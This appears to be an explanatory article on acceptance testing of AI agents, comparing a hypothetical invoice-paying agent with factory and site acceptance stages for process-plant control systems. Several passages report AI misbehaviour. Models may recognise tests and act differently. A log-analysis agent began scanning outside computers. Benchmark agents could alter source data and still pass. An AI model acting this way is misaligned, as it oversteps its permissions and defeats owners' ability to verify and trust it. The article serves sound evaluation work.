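# Acceptance testing of autonomous AI agents: in the laboratory and at the place of use

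## What it means to accept an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model together with the software, tools and permissions that let it carry out a task in several steps and change things outside the conversation, such as by sending an email, updating a database or paying a bill. Acceptance testing is the testing a customer uses to decide whether to put a system into use. Buyers of machinery and software have relied on it for decades, and process plants do it first at the supplier's works and then on site. Acceptance testing of agents is much less established. Most of the evidence about agents comes from laboratory evaluations, which developers and researchers run before release on tasks and environments built for testing. The agent is then used elsewhere, with the data, software and habits of a particular organisation. That organisation, the owner, has to decide what evidence is good enough to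 accept the agent.

A hypothetical wholesaler receives 4,000 supplier invoices a month and wants an agent to do most of what its accounts clerks now do by hand. The agent would read invoices from email, match each one to a purchase order, schedule payments of up to $5,000, and write to suppliers when information is missing or inconsistent. Clerks would still handle larger payments. A 1% error rate would mean 40 mishandled invoices a month, and money sent to the wrong account is hard to recover.

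### What the agent consists of

The model is the part that gets most of the attention. It is usually a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text that takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a mailbox on its own. For that it needs a scaffold, which many authors call a harness. This is the software that gives the model instructions and information, runs its tool calls and keeps its memory.

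For one invoice, the process goes roughly like this. The scaffold combines the standing instructions, the email with its attachment and a list of available tools into a text for the model. The model outputs a request, for example to look up a purchase order by its number. The scaffold checks that the request has the right form, searches the order database, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The model may then output a request for the supplier's bank details, and after that one for a payment. The loop ends when the model produces a final message or the scaffold reaches a limit on the number of steps.

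*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's operation as a feedback loop. At step t the agent has a state sₜ, which covers its working text and any stored memory. The scaffold selects part of that state, c(sₜ), and the model produces an action aₜ from it, with some randomness. The outside world returns an observation oₜ, and the scaffold computes the next state, sₜ₊₁, from sₜ, aₜ and oₜ. The model receives only the selection, so if the scaffold drops the second page of a long invoice to save space, even a better model will not match the items on that page.

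An agent also has instructions, which are text describing the job, what counts as a match, and when to stop and ask. Its tools are the functions the model can call, here for reading mail, searching orders, scheduling payments and sending messages. Permissions determine what those tools may access or change, and with whose credentials. Memory carries information from one task to the next, such as a note that a certain supplier always bills freight separately. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), has a longer list, with separate entries for planning, the protocols that connect agents to tools, logging, and controls such as human approvals.

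IMDA also distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy, which people tend to conflate when they call an agent powerful. Its action-space is the range of actions it can take, which depends on its tools and permissions. Its autonomy is the degree to which it can decide how to reach a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. The wholesaler's $5,000 limit could be set through either permissions or instructions. If the payment system rejects anything larger, the limit is a permission, and trying to schedule a $5,001 payment is a decent test of it. If the limit is only in the instructions, the model will probably follow it nearly always, but a tester can never completely rule out an exception. IMDA recommends building such limits into the system where possible.

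### Why the model alone is the wrong thing to accept

Test results suggest that accepting a model once does not justify using it in any product. Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults for agents to repair, with two runs for each combination. The plainest scaffold had no retries or checks. The fullest added self-checking, detection of repeated actions, and a way to roll back to an earlier state. Going from the plainest to the fullest raised scores by 8.5 to 13 percentage points, depending on the model. Changing the model within one scaffold moved scores by only 2.5 to 5 points, and a different model scored highest in each scaffold.

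That last result is weaker than it sounds. In the middle scaffold, the leading model was ahead by half a point, which is one task in one of the two runs. The experimenters had also picked models with similar rankings on a public leaderboard, so the models had little room to differ. When the gap between models is wide, the model matters a great deal. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, cites a rise from 49.0% to 73.2% on coding tasks when Claude Opus 4 replaced the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same scaffold. A better scaffold also doesn't have to be bigger. In the same survey, a scaffold of about 100 lines of code scored within a point of a much richer one.

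These results all come from coding, which is very different from accounts payable. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports results from simulated retail customer service, which is somewhat closer. Changing the scaffold moved the same model's score by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the test had only 15 tasks per combination, so the largest difference amounts to four tasks, and noise from a single trial could account for about two of them. The result is consistent with the coding results but adds little evidence.

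A score can also stay about the same while the behaviour behind it changes. *CORE-Bench* tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) compares how one model, Claude Opus 4.6, got its answers on that benchmark in two scaffolds. In one, 41% of the agent's answers came from the text output of unmodified code and 3% from looking at a figure. In the other, the shares were 21% and 31%. According to the study, agents with similar accuracy can fail in quite different ways. This may matter more to an owner than the score. Two invoice agents might each get 97% of payments right, but if one misreads scanned invoices and the other mishandles credit notes, the wholesaler would need different safeguards for each.

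Acceptance therefore applies to a specific assembly of model, scaffold, instructions, tools, permissions and memory. For an owner, it also applies to the place where that assembly is used. A wrong call to a payment tool has different consequences when the tool is connected to the wholesaler's bank rather than a practice ledger, even if the scaffold is identical.

### Acceptance as a decision

The IEEE, the engineers' professional body, has a standard definition of acceptance testing as testing that determines whether a system satisfies its acceptance criteria and enables the customer to decide whether to accept it. The software-quality company Squoring reproduces this definition in its glossary. The customer's decision does not follow automatically from the test result. A customer might turn down a system that passed because the business has since changed, or accept one that failed on something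 minor.

American procurement law makes the same separation in more detail. Under *46.101 Definitions*, part of the US Federal Acquisition Regulation, acceptance is the act by which an authorised representative of the government takes ownership of goods or approves services. *46.502 Responsibility for acceptance* makes the contracting officer responsible for this. Under *46.501 General*, acceptance acknowledges that the goods or services meet the contract's requirements, ordinarily with a signed certificate. The regulation also allows conditional acceptance, where the contractor must correct any shortcomings by a specified date. The wholesaler could reasonably do the same. Its finance director might accept the agent for plain invoices and give the supplier until March to fix the handling of credit notes.

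Acceptance works only if the supplier and the owner agree before the test on what evidence will count. Otherwise, either side can dispute a result it doesn't like. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) recommends that organisations set criteria for correctness, safety and compliance, and define them over many runs rather than one, because an agent may handle the same input differently each time.

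Benchmarking differs from acceptance testing, although sales presentations often include results from both. A benchmark compares systems on a fixed set of tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam et al., 2026) analysed 22 agent benchmarks to estimate how well their rankings would hold up if the test conditions changed. It divided the variance from lasting differences between the things ranked by the sum of that variance and the variance from conditions that can reorder them, so a value of 1 means a perfectly stable ranking. The values ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for complete systems, each a fixed pairing of model and scaffold, and from 0.148 to 0.841 for models considered apart from their scaffolds.

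This helps anyone drawing up a shortlist of finished products, and is a reason to distrust rankings of models. But a ranking does not settle whether to accept a system, because even the top-ranked one may make unacceptable errors, such as paying duplicate invoices. Hardy and colleagues also point out that stable results on new tasks similar to the benchmark's do not establish that the benchmark represents real-world uses.

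Monitoring means watching the agent after acceptance, with alerts on odd sequences of actions and regular samples for a person to read. An owner needs it because no test covers everything that suppliers will send next year. But it is a poor substitute for acceptance testing, because by the time monitoring reveals a wrong payment, the money has usually gone.

### Built to specification, or fit for the job

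Engineers divide the evidence for acceptance into verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that it does the job its users need done. Suppose the wholesaler's specification requires the agent to pay whenever the invoice total equals the total on the purchase order. The supplier verifies the agent by testing it on 500 sample invoices, and it gets every one right. But deliveries often arrive a few boxes short, and the clerks have always checked with the warehouse before paying, which nobody wrote down. The agent would fail validation even though it meets its specification, because it pays for goods that never arrived.

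With ordinary software, verification is the easier half, since a tester can compare the output with an expected one. Verifying an agent is harder because, as Huo and colleagues note, the same request can produce several equally acceptable answers, and what is acceptable may depend on who reads it. For example, two quite different emails asking a supplier for a missing order number could both be fine. But a payment to the wrong account is wrong however the agent words its report. Fixed checks can therefore still cover much of the invoice agent's work, but a person will need to judge the correspondence.

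An agent may also reach the right result despite a fault. It could schedule the right amount without ever opening the purchase order, because the invoice happened to be correct. Huo and colleagues want testers to examine the trajectory, the recorded sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and responses, and argue that many failures are visible only there. The wholesaler can check trajectories only if the supplier hands over the logs, so access to them becomes a matter for the contract.

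### Who can see what

No single party sees the whole agent. IMDA describes a chain from model developers through platform, tool and system providers to the deploying organisation and its users. Four parties are enough for the invoice agent. The first two rows of the table both list suppliers, and one company may fill both roles. A wholesaler that built its own agent would be its own installer.

| Party | In the invoice example | Can see and test | Usually cannot see |
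|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The AI company that trained the model | The model's training, and its behaviour on large sets of test tasks | The wholesaler's instructions, tools and records |
| Vendor or installer | The firm that sells the invoice product and sets it up | The scaffold, the default settings, results on sample invoices | How the developer trained the model; the wholesaler's live data before installation |
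| Owner | The wholesaler | Permissions, live connections, its own records, results on real work | The inside of the model, and often much of the scaffold |
| Staff beside the agent | The accounts clerks | Unwritten rules, odd suppliers, whether a message makes sense | The agent's intermediate steps, unless the logs are open to them |

Acceptance tends to go wrong at the gaps in the last column. IMDA reports one such gap at the pharmaceutical company MSD, which has 75,000 employees and uses agents from several software vendors. Each vendor would have tested its agent within its own product, but nobody may have thoroughly tested actions that cross from one vendor's system into another's. MSD therefore confined vendors' agents to their own products by default. The wholesaler cannot do that, because its agent's job is to carry information from the mailbox to the order database and from there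 to the payment system. The supplier may never have tested that chain.

IMDA warns that owners can find it hard to tell what information a third party's agent relies on or how it stores data. It advises them to request disclosures, separate credentials for each agent and logs of tool calls. An owner who cannot get these should consider a different product or a smaller job for the agent.

The clerks are easily overlooked because they neither sell the agent nor sign for it. But they know details of the work, such as which supplier sends every invoice twice, and they are the people who will catch or miss the agent's mistakes. They may miss some because of automation bias, which IMDA describes as the tendency to over-trust a system that has worked well so far. No developer can measure from outside whether a clerk still reads the fortieth approval request of the morning once the agent is in use.

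Some facts about the agent clearly fall to one party to check. The developer can find out how often the model misreads a blurred scan, and only the wholesaler can find out whether its own supplier records are up to date. Many other facts depend on more than one party. An email giving new bank details for a known supplier, for example, may be genuine or fraudulent. How the agent handles it depends on the model's training, the vendor's instructions, whether the payment tool accepts an account number that is not on file, and whether a clerk reviews it. The vendor can test some of this in advance with invented suppliers and a practice ledger. Before letting the agent schedule payments, the wholesaler therefore has to work out what it can learn about the agent before it is installed and what it can learn only in its own systems.

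## How a process plant accepts a control system

Process plants, such as chemical works, paper mills and water treatment plants, test a control system both in a workshop and on site. Faults are much easier to correct in a workshop than in a half-built plant, but some exist only once the system is on site. *Automation systems in the process industry* (2024), the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 62381, contains requirements and checklists for four of the tests. Its introduction mentions the long discussions that owners, buyers and vendors have had over who must do what before the owner accepts a system. The buyer may be a separate company from the owner, such as an engineering contractor.

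A single tank can illustrate the stages. Its control system has to keep the liquid at 60% of the tank's height by adjusting an inlet valve. If the level reaches 90%, the system must sound an alarm and stop the feed pump. A sensor transmits the level as an electric current, from 4 milliamps for an empty tank to 20 for a full one.

### At the supplier's works

The factory acceptance test (FAT) comes first. IEC defines it as inspection and testing to show that the system, or a part of it, meets its specification, typically at the vendor's facility. The controllers and operator screens are there without the tank, so the testers feed a current into the input terminals in place of the sensor's signal. At 13.6 milliamps the screen should show 60%. At 18.4 milliamps, which corresponds to 90%, the alarm should sound and the output to the pump should switch off.

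The FAT checklist begins with documents, including a functional specification, which lists what the system must do but not how. It then covers the hardware and software inventory, wiring, alarms, user accounts, network security, and start-up, shutdown and restart. Testers also make one of two duplicate units fail to see whether the other takes over. These checks can reveal a wrong scale, a missing alarm or a standby controller that fails to take over, but not later installation errors, such as a level sensor mounted too low. The FAT ends with a report, a list of open faults and a certificate.

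The 2024 edition of the standard added an optional factory integration test (FIT), according to IEC's summary of the changes since 2012. In this test, the vendor connects some or all of the subsystems at its own facility and shows that they work together. The FIT has its own report and fault list. If the feed pump has a controller from another manufacturer, testers in the FAT can check only that the tank's control system sends a stop command. In the FIT, they connect the two and see whether the pump's controller responds. They might find that one system sends temperatures in Fahrenheit and the other reads them as Celsius, or that nobody set up the pump's controller to read the command. The test is probably optional because bringing every subsystem to one workshop is expensive.

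### On site, before the plant runs

In a plant, a site acceptance test (SAT) is much narrower than the owner's acceptance of the whole system. IEC defines it as inspection and testing at the site to demonstrate that the installation follows the applicable standards, codes, specifications and installation instructions. With the equipment in the plant's control room and connected to its power supply and network, testers compare the inventory with the paperwork, inspect the wiring, switch the system on, and check inputs, outputs and screens. They may find a card that came loose in transport, an old software version or a cable on the wrong terminal.

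The SAT checklist is shorter than the FAT checklist and has no separate headings for alarms, user accounts or restart, so an SAT that finds no faults means little unless a good FAT came first. The SAT, like the FAT, ends with a report and a certificate. The separate on-site checks for AI agents have no settled names, so it makes sense to use "site acceptance test" more broadly, for all checks in the owner's systems.

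Loop checks test each chain from a sensor through the controller to a valve or motor. IEC 62382, a companion standard to IEC 62381, covers them. At the tank, a technician applies a known pressure to the level sensor, and a colleague at the screen confirms that the right tank shows the right level. The colleague then sets the valve to 50%, and the technician checks that it is half open. This catches crossed cables and valves that close when they should open. Tests at the supplier's works could not have found either fault, because the cables and valves were not there. The stage ends when the technicians have signed off every loop individually.

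The site integration test (SIT) shows that all the subsystems work together according to the specification. Its checklist covers communications, the operator interface, hardwired signals and functionality. The fire alarm system, which may never have been at the vendor's workshop, is now in place, so testers can trigger an alarm and see whether the feed pump stops. If the alarm sounds but the pump keeps running, the fault lies in the connection between them, even though each may have passed its own test. The SIT ends with another certificate, before the tank is filled.

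### Water first, then chemicals

In cold commissioning, the plant runs on water or another harmless substance before any chemical enters it. For the first time on site, the control system's actions change what its sensors measure. Water flows in, the level rises and the controller closes the valve. The team may find a leak, a pump that turns backwards, or a controller that overcorrects and makes the level swing between 50% and 70%. The stage ends when the equipment has gone through its planned operations and the team has repaired any fault that would make it unsafe to bring in chemicals.

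Hot commissioning runs the actual chemical process before production begins. Unlike water, the real liquid may react and give off heat. It is also more likely to foam, and a layer of foam can make a level sensor read too high. Mistakes now have real consequences, so operators usually begin at a reduced rate and stay close to the controls. The stage ends when the plant runs steadily enough to start production.

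The contract, rather than IEC 62381, sets the terms of the last test, the performance run. The plant makes saleable product for an agreed period, for example 72 hours, and the parties compare its output, quality and energy use with the guaranteed figures. A plant that holds the tank's level at 60% throughout can still fail because it uses too much steam. The run's strength is that it tests everything at once, but this can make it hard to tell which supplier is to blame for a bad result. A three-day run in May is also weak evidence of how the plant will behave in January. The run ends with acceptance and final payment, or with repairs, a repeat run or compensation.

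### Running the controls on a simulated plant

By the time of cold commissioning, the whole plant is standing idle, so faults are expensive. Virtual commissioning can find some of them earlier. Engineers connect the real control software to a simulated plant. For example, when the software outputs a valve position, the simulation calculates how the tank level would change and returns the matching sensor signal.

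For the tank, the calculation can be as simple as

dh/dt = (q_in − q_out) / A

where h is the level, q_in and q_out are the flows in and out, and A is the area of the tank's base. If 20 litres a second flow into a tank with a base of 2 square metres and 10 flow out, the level rises by 5 millimetres a second. In a simple FAT, a tester sets the level by hand and it stays there whatever the valve does. In virtual commissioning the level responds to the valve. Engineers can therefore find a filling sequence that never finishes, or two controllers that keep undoing each other's work.

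*Virtual commissioning* (2016), a standard from the German engineers' association VDI, says the method is meant to reveal and correct faults that come from the engineering of the automation system. The draft revision, VDI's *Virtual commissioning* (2023), describes the method as established in almost all areas of automation technology. Nearly all process plants begin with a steady-state design model of the process, which gives them a starting point for virtual commissioning. In Control Engineering's *Simulation needs to overcome perceived complexity and trust issues*, the supplier Emerson describes its own way of extending such a model into a dynamic simulation of the whole plant.

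Simulated parts tend to be perfect. A simulated valve moves at once, while a real one may respond after a second, or stick, and its two position switches may show it as neither open nor shut while it is moving. Control software developed with perfect valves may raise a false alarm at that moment, or wait forever for a signal. Engineers can add such faults to the simulation, but only the ones they think of.

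Shared mistakes are harder to deal with. If a drawing gives the wrong pipe diameter, and engineers use it for both the control software and the simulation, the two will agree and the mistake will go unnoticed until water flows through the pipe. Virtual commissioning can greatly reduce the number of faults that reach the site, but it cannot replace running the plant.

### What the standard leaves out

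IEC 62381 defines cold and hot commissioning but has no requirements for carrying them out. It includes a few network checks and refers to IEC 62443 for full cybersecurity. Pharmaceutical plants have additional rules. The standard also excludes safety systems and advanced process control, the two exclusions most relevant to AI agents.

A safety instrumented system brings the plant to a safe state when the ordinary controls have failed to. At the tank, it might be a second level sensor with its own logic unit, which cuts power to the pump when the tank is 95% full. Owners can use IEC 62381 for basic checks of such a system, but IEC 61511 governs its validation. Under that standard, engineers first specify what triggers each safety function, what it must do, how fast, and how reliably. They then validate the installed system against this specification before anything hazardous enters the plant.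 At the tank, they raise the level signal to 95% and check that the pump stops and stays off until someone resets it. They also test what happens when the sensor is faulty or the power fails.

Testing alone can't establish a safety function's reliability. At the second of the standard's four safety integrity levels, a function that has to act only occasionally must fail, on average, less than once in every 100 times the plant needs it. Checking this by testing could mean letting a tank nearly overflow hundreds of times, so engineers calculate the probability of failure instead. For a single chain of sensor, logic and switch, the average probability is roughly λT/2, where λ is the rate of dangerous hidden failures and T is the time between tests. With one such failure per 100 years and a test every year, the probability is 0.005, or 1 in 200.

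An owner cannot do this calculation for an agent, because nobody has failure rates for a language model that remain valid from one job to the next. But the arrangement is still worth copying. Like the second level sensor, a payment system that rejects anything over $5,000 is simple, separate from the thing it guards against, and possible to test thoroughly.

Advanced process control is the part of a plant most like an agent. IEC defines it as tools and techniques that take automation beyond the limits of single-loop control, such as holding one tank at one level. A common form is model predictive control. The software predicts how the plant would respond to different combinations of moves, picks the best one within set limits, carries out the first move, and starts again with new measurements. Like an agent, it chooses among many possible actions in pursuit of a goal, and it usually acts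 by giving targets to simpler systems. Its performance depends on how well its model fits the particular plant, so a tester cannot just work through a list of inputs and correct outputs, as they could for the alarm at 90%. The standard does not cover how to test such a system, which is what an agent's owner would most like to learn from it.

### A learning controller in a real plant

At a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, two companies had to work out acceptance stages for an even less predictable system, a controller that had learned by trial and error. The plant makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, and belonged to JSR until that part of the business became ENEOS Materials in April 2022. In one distillation column, operators had to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, to save steam. Conventional and advanced control had not managed this,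 partly because rain and snow disturbed the process. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes.

The automation supplier Yokogawa proposed reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns from a score for the results. Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology had developed the algorithm in 2018 and had since tried it on a training rig with three water tanks and on a simulation of an entire plant. *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (2020) explains why such a program should train on a model before it runs on the real plant. The program's first actions are random, so learning on the plant itself would take a prohibitive amount of data, and the early safety violations would happen there.

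The project ran from August 2020 to February 2022. According to Yokogawa (2022), the companies built a simulation from the plant's design information and trained the algorithm on it. They then checked the resulting controller against past operating data to see whether it was stable and what it would have done when problems occurred. Next, they checked it on live data and asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. According to a summary from Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency (FDMA), the test used a year of data from the real equipment. It is sensible to train on simulated data and test on real data, because a controller may do well in a simulation by exploiting the simulation's peculiarities.

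Engineers can't fully test a controller on past data, though. If an operator opened a valve by 5% and the controller would have opened it by 15%, the records contain only the column's response to the 5% opening.

The next stage largely dealt with that problem. For six months, operators reviewed the valve settings the controller recommended and typed in the ones they accepted. The column was now responding to the controller's choices, though only the approved ones. Control Global reports that if the controller's behaviour was hard to explain, or its energy benefit unclear, the team went back to training. The FDMA summary describes a system in which the operator always decides, but METI's *スマート保安事例集*, a casebook of subsidised safety projects from Japan's economy ministry, already gives automatic control as the eventual aim.

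The controller operated the valves itself for 35 days (840 hours), from January 17 to February 21, 2022. The companies report no manual takeover and no product outside its specification. They had limited the range of the controller's outputs and kept the existing alarms and interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold. Operators could stop the AI and return to normal control, and there was a plan for malfunctions. Yokogawa built the AI system, and JSR, the plant's owner, assessed its safety and validity.

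Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that during those 35 days, operators phoned one of the plant's staff several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The run continued, which may well have been the right decision, since some of the unusual moves were apparently good ones. But the absence of manual takeovers is slightly weaker evidence than it sounds, because an operator who is nervous about a controller may still hesitate to stop it for fear of ruining a world record.

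The controller resumed operation after a maintenance shutdown and ran for most of a year. Yokogawa (2023) reports that it remained stable as temperatures varied by about 40°C between summer and winter, and that it used 40% less steam to maintain the liquid level than manual control had. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the system in March 2023. In 2026 one of its managers reported more than four years of operation without problems related to the model.

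The accounts disagree about whether the model changed after the shutdown. The 2023 announcement says the same model could remain in use after changes to the plant during the shutdown, and presents this as a sign of robustness. The later account on Yokogawa's website says a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after that shutdown. Perhaps "the same model" means the same basic design with some adjustments. But if the version was new, the 35-day run tested its predecessor, and neither account explains how much of the testing the companies repeated.

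All of the results come from the two companies. The Control Global article reports a talk by the ENEOS manager at Yokogawa's own user conference, and Yokogawa sponsored the coverage. The two government publications describe the design and the expected benefits but contain no independent measurements. In an interview in Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry* (2023), a Yokogawa vice president says the company checked the model against the Japanese government's guidelines on AI reliability. One manager from Yokogawa and one from the plant had sat on the committee that wrote those guidelines, so the check was hardly independent, though it may have been just as careful.

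The published acceptance criteria are also vague. According to FDMA's summary, the guidelines separate quality in use from external and internal quality. For the column, quality in use included higher energy efficiency than before. The corresponding external quality requirement was that the controller should propose settings that keep efficiency "above a certain level". No figure is given for that level, though the companies may have had exact figures internally.

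The basic claim that the controller works is still quite believable, because a chemical company has little reason to leave a bad one on a column for four years. The 40% is harder to judge. There is also evidence from a second site, though from the same supplier. Yokogawa has since used the same approach at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, again with a simulator first and then in three phases, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*. Cook (2025) reports savings there of 10–15% in steam and in amine, the liquid that removes acid gases, and about 5% in electricity.

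### From plant stages to agent stages

Most stages of plant acceptance have a rough counterpart for an agent, including shadow running and limited-authority running. In shadow running, the agent receives live work and decides what it would do, but the owner blocks its actions. In limited-authority running, the agent's actions take effect, but only within tight limits or with a person's approval.

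Shadow running only partly matches cold commissioning. In cold commissioning, the control system moves real valves, but the plant contains only harmless water. In shadow running, the agent receives real inputs, but its actions are not carried out. Both prevent damage, but shadow running shows only how the agent would handle a real supplier's messy invoice, not what happens after a payment goes through. The six months at Yokkaichi, when operators entered the settings by hand, are closer to limited-authority running with approval.

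| Plant stage | Nearest counterpart for an agent | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| FAT | Supplier's test of the complete agent against its specification | Sample invoices and a practice ledger |
| FIT | Supplier's test with copies of the connected systems | Test versions of the mailbox, order database and payment system |
| Virtual commissioning | Test in a simulation of the owner's site | Invented suppliers who reply to emails and send corrected invoices |
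| SAT, in the narrow sense | Check of the installation | Right model version, instructions and permissions |
| Loop checks | One harmless call through each tool | The agent looks up a known order, and a clerk confirms the result |
| SIT | One test case through all the systems | A marked invoice travels from the mailbox to the payment queue, where a clerk cancels it |
| Cold commissioning | Shadow running | The agent processes this week's invoices, but cannot pay or send anything |
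| Hot commissioning | Limited-authority running | Small payments to a few known suppliers, with a clerk's approval |
| Performance run | A fixed period of normal work, measured against the acceptance criteria | One full month of invoices, including the month-end rush |

The most obvious limit of this comparison is that an agent's task can be harder to specify. "Sound the alarm at 90%" is unambiguous, but the wholesaler wants its agent to query anything unusual about an invoice, and two experienced clerks might disagree on what that includes. The agent can't pass a factory test without a specification of what counts as unusual, and nobody has managed to write one.

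A working alarm does the same thing every time it has the same settings and input, so one test of each signal is good evidence of how it will behave. Agents vary from run to run, so one successful pass through the checklist shows that an agent can do the job, but not how often it will succeed.

The alarm also works the same whether the current comes from a sensor or a tester's box. A language model, however, can sometimes recognise a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may behave differently as a result. For example, an invoice from "Test Supplier 1" for exactly $100.00 is a fairly strong sign of a test. This weakens the evidence from every stage that uses invented work, even if the agent's supplier carried out that stage carefully.

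Finally, an agent's supplier can often change it remotely. Plant control systems get updates too, but the owner normally decides when to install them. An agent's model usually runs on someone else's computers, and the supplier may replace it or rewrite the standing instructions when nobody at the wholesaler expects it. The staff at Yokkaichi were relaxed about the new model they were preparing because they could go straight back to the current one if it didn't work. The wholesaler can go back only if its supplier keeps the old version available.

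## Writing down what the agent must do

Each stage of plant acceptance compares the system with its specification, so a mistake in the specification can go undetected through all of them. *Out of control* (2003), a booklet from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) on why control systems fail, suggests that this is common. It is based on 34 incidents, including fatal crushings, gas releases and the listing of a drilling rig. Inadequate specification was the primary cause of 44% of them, according to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004). Changes after commissioning caused 20%, design and implementation 15%, operation and maintenance 15%, and installation and commissioning 6%.

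The analysis dates from 1995, and its 44% is only 15 of 34 incidents. HSE reprinted it unchanged in 2003 because it considered the findings still valid. HSE wrote the booklet to raise awareness of obvious, preventable defects, so the incidents are unlikely to be a fair sample of control-system failures. Even if they were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 29% to 61%. Hindsight may also inflate the 44%, since after an accident it is easy to think that the specification should have covered whatever went wrong.

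So the 44% can't be applied to AI agents. A language model can also fail to follow a clear instruction, which rarely happens with an alarm relay. But a bad specification causes harm in the same way. *Control*, a chapter of the accident casebook *What Went Wrong?*, describes a firefighting water supply with a low-pressure alarm. Someone closed off the supply by mistake, but the water trapped in the pipe kept its pressure, so the alarm didn't sound. The alarm could detect low pressure, as specified, and would have passed a factory test, but the designers had wanted to know whether water was available.

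### Why an agent is harder to specify

People give agents tasks in ordinary language, which leaves a lot out. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how well models fill the gaps. They collected 60 requirements for three writing tasks, such as travel advice, and gave the models prompts that stated only half of the requirements for the task. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. For requirements that apply only under certain conditions, the figure was 22.9%. Many of an accounts office's practices are conditional in this way, such as checking with the warehouse if a delivery was short. Newer models probably guess better, but a model can't learn from general training what a particular wholesaler does about short deliveries.

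Much office practice is also unwritten. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) relates this to the philosopher Michael Polanyi's point that people can do more than they can readily state. Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026), in *Era by Eon*, tested agents on questions about an invented company. When the question or a document stated every rule, the four strongest models answered 22 to 25 of 27 questions correctly. When the answer depended on a fact that no document stated, the best agent was right in 18 of 24 attempts, and four of the six models were right in at most 6. The comparison is rough because there were only eight questions of this second type. It may also overstate how well agents would handle unwritten practice, because the missing fact was always somewhere in the company's data, for example in a recorded phone call, while the clerks' habits may not be recorded at all.

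Written rules can also be wrong. In a worked example in *TRACE* (2026), an agent handles a $45,000 invoice under a procedure that requires a procurement review only from $50,000. The company has since lowered the threshold to $25,000 but has not updated the procedure. The supplier's record has a field marking it for review, but the agent has no instruction to check that field. An agent that follows the written procedure will repeat the error on every invoice between the two thresholds.

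Finally, a task can have more than one right outcome. If a supplier bills for ten boxes and the warehouse received eight, one clerk might pay for eight and query the rest, while another holds the whole payment. The wholesaler has to decide whether both are acceptable. If they are, the specification should state what they have in common, which is that the wholesaler does not pay for the missing boxes.

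Expecting a complete specification before anyone has seen the agent work is therefore unrealistic. Cannavale, Della Porta and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents*, interviewed 36 practitioners and found that teams typically outline the need, then repeatedly build a version, watch what it does and revise what they ask for. One developer described a log-analysis agent that took its role as an "analyst" too literally and began writing scripts to scan outside computers, which nobody had thought to forbid.

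With this way of working, the requirements may drift towards whatever the agent happens to do. Some interviewees had no separate specification because the agent's instructions served as one. In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) criticise burying such decisions in prompts and tool settings. The wholesaler can reasonably use trial versions to discover requirements, but it should then put them in a separate document and finalise it before the acceptance test. Otherwise the supplier can edit the instructions and the standard for judging them at the same time.

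### The parts of a specification

According to the survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), requirements for an agent should cover the intended service, the authority the agent receives and the conditions for accepting its behaviour. Arora and colleagues add stop conditions, trusted sources of information and rules for handing work to a person. For the invoice agent, the result could look like this:

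| Part | Entry for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Operating boundary | Invoices in English and US dollars, sent to the accounts mailbox by suppliers already on file, with a purchase order; no credit notes |
| Successful case | One payment to the right supplier, with the right amount, account and date, for goods the warehouse has received; order and delivery record attached |
| Forbidden acts | Paying an unverified account; changing a supplier's bank details; paying over $5,000 without approval |
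| Cases for a person | Order and invoice conflict; a supplier sends new bank details; a supplier threatens legal action |
| Time and cost | A decision within one working day; at most 40 tool calls and $0.50 of computing per invoice |
| Missing information | Hold the payment and ask for the missing item; after two working days without a reply, pass the case to a clerk |

The operating boundary resembles what robot engineers call an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a machine may operate. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), all later guarantees lapse outside that domain, even if the machine is physically capable of the task. Likewise, the invoice agent should pass German invoices to a clerk if the acceptance test contained none. It may read them very well, but the wholesaler has no evidence that it does.

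The definition of a successful case matters because testers tend to check less than the job requires. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, examined the tests for 25 software tasks and found that in 13 of them, an agent could alter the source data and still pass. In one task, the agent had to upload a list of users. Six tests checked that its script ran and put a non-empty file in the right place, but none compared the file with the list. The wholesaler would make the same mistake if it counted an invoice as successful just because a payment went out, so each item in the definition needs its own check.

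Arora and colleagues propose three tiers for specifying which acts are forbidden and which cases need a person: actions the agent may take alone, actions it may only propose, and actions it may never take. They would also reject using an agent where its actions are irreversible or high-stakes. Taken literally, this would rule out an agent that pays bills. The wholesaler can largely avoid the problem by having the agent schedule payments for the next day's run, so that a clerk can still cancel them.

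Limits on time and cost are easy to forget because clerks rarely need them. A clerk who has written to a supplier three times without a reply will give up or phone, but an agent without a stop condition may keep writing. Arora and colleagues identify missing stop conditions as a common source of runaway behaviour.

### When information is missing

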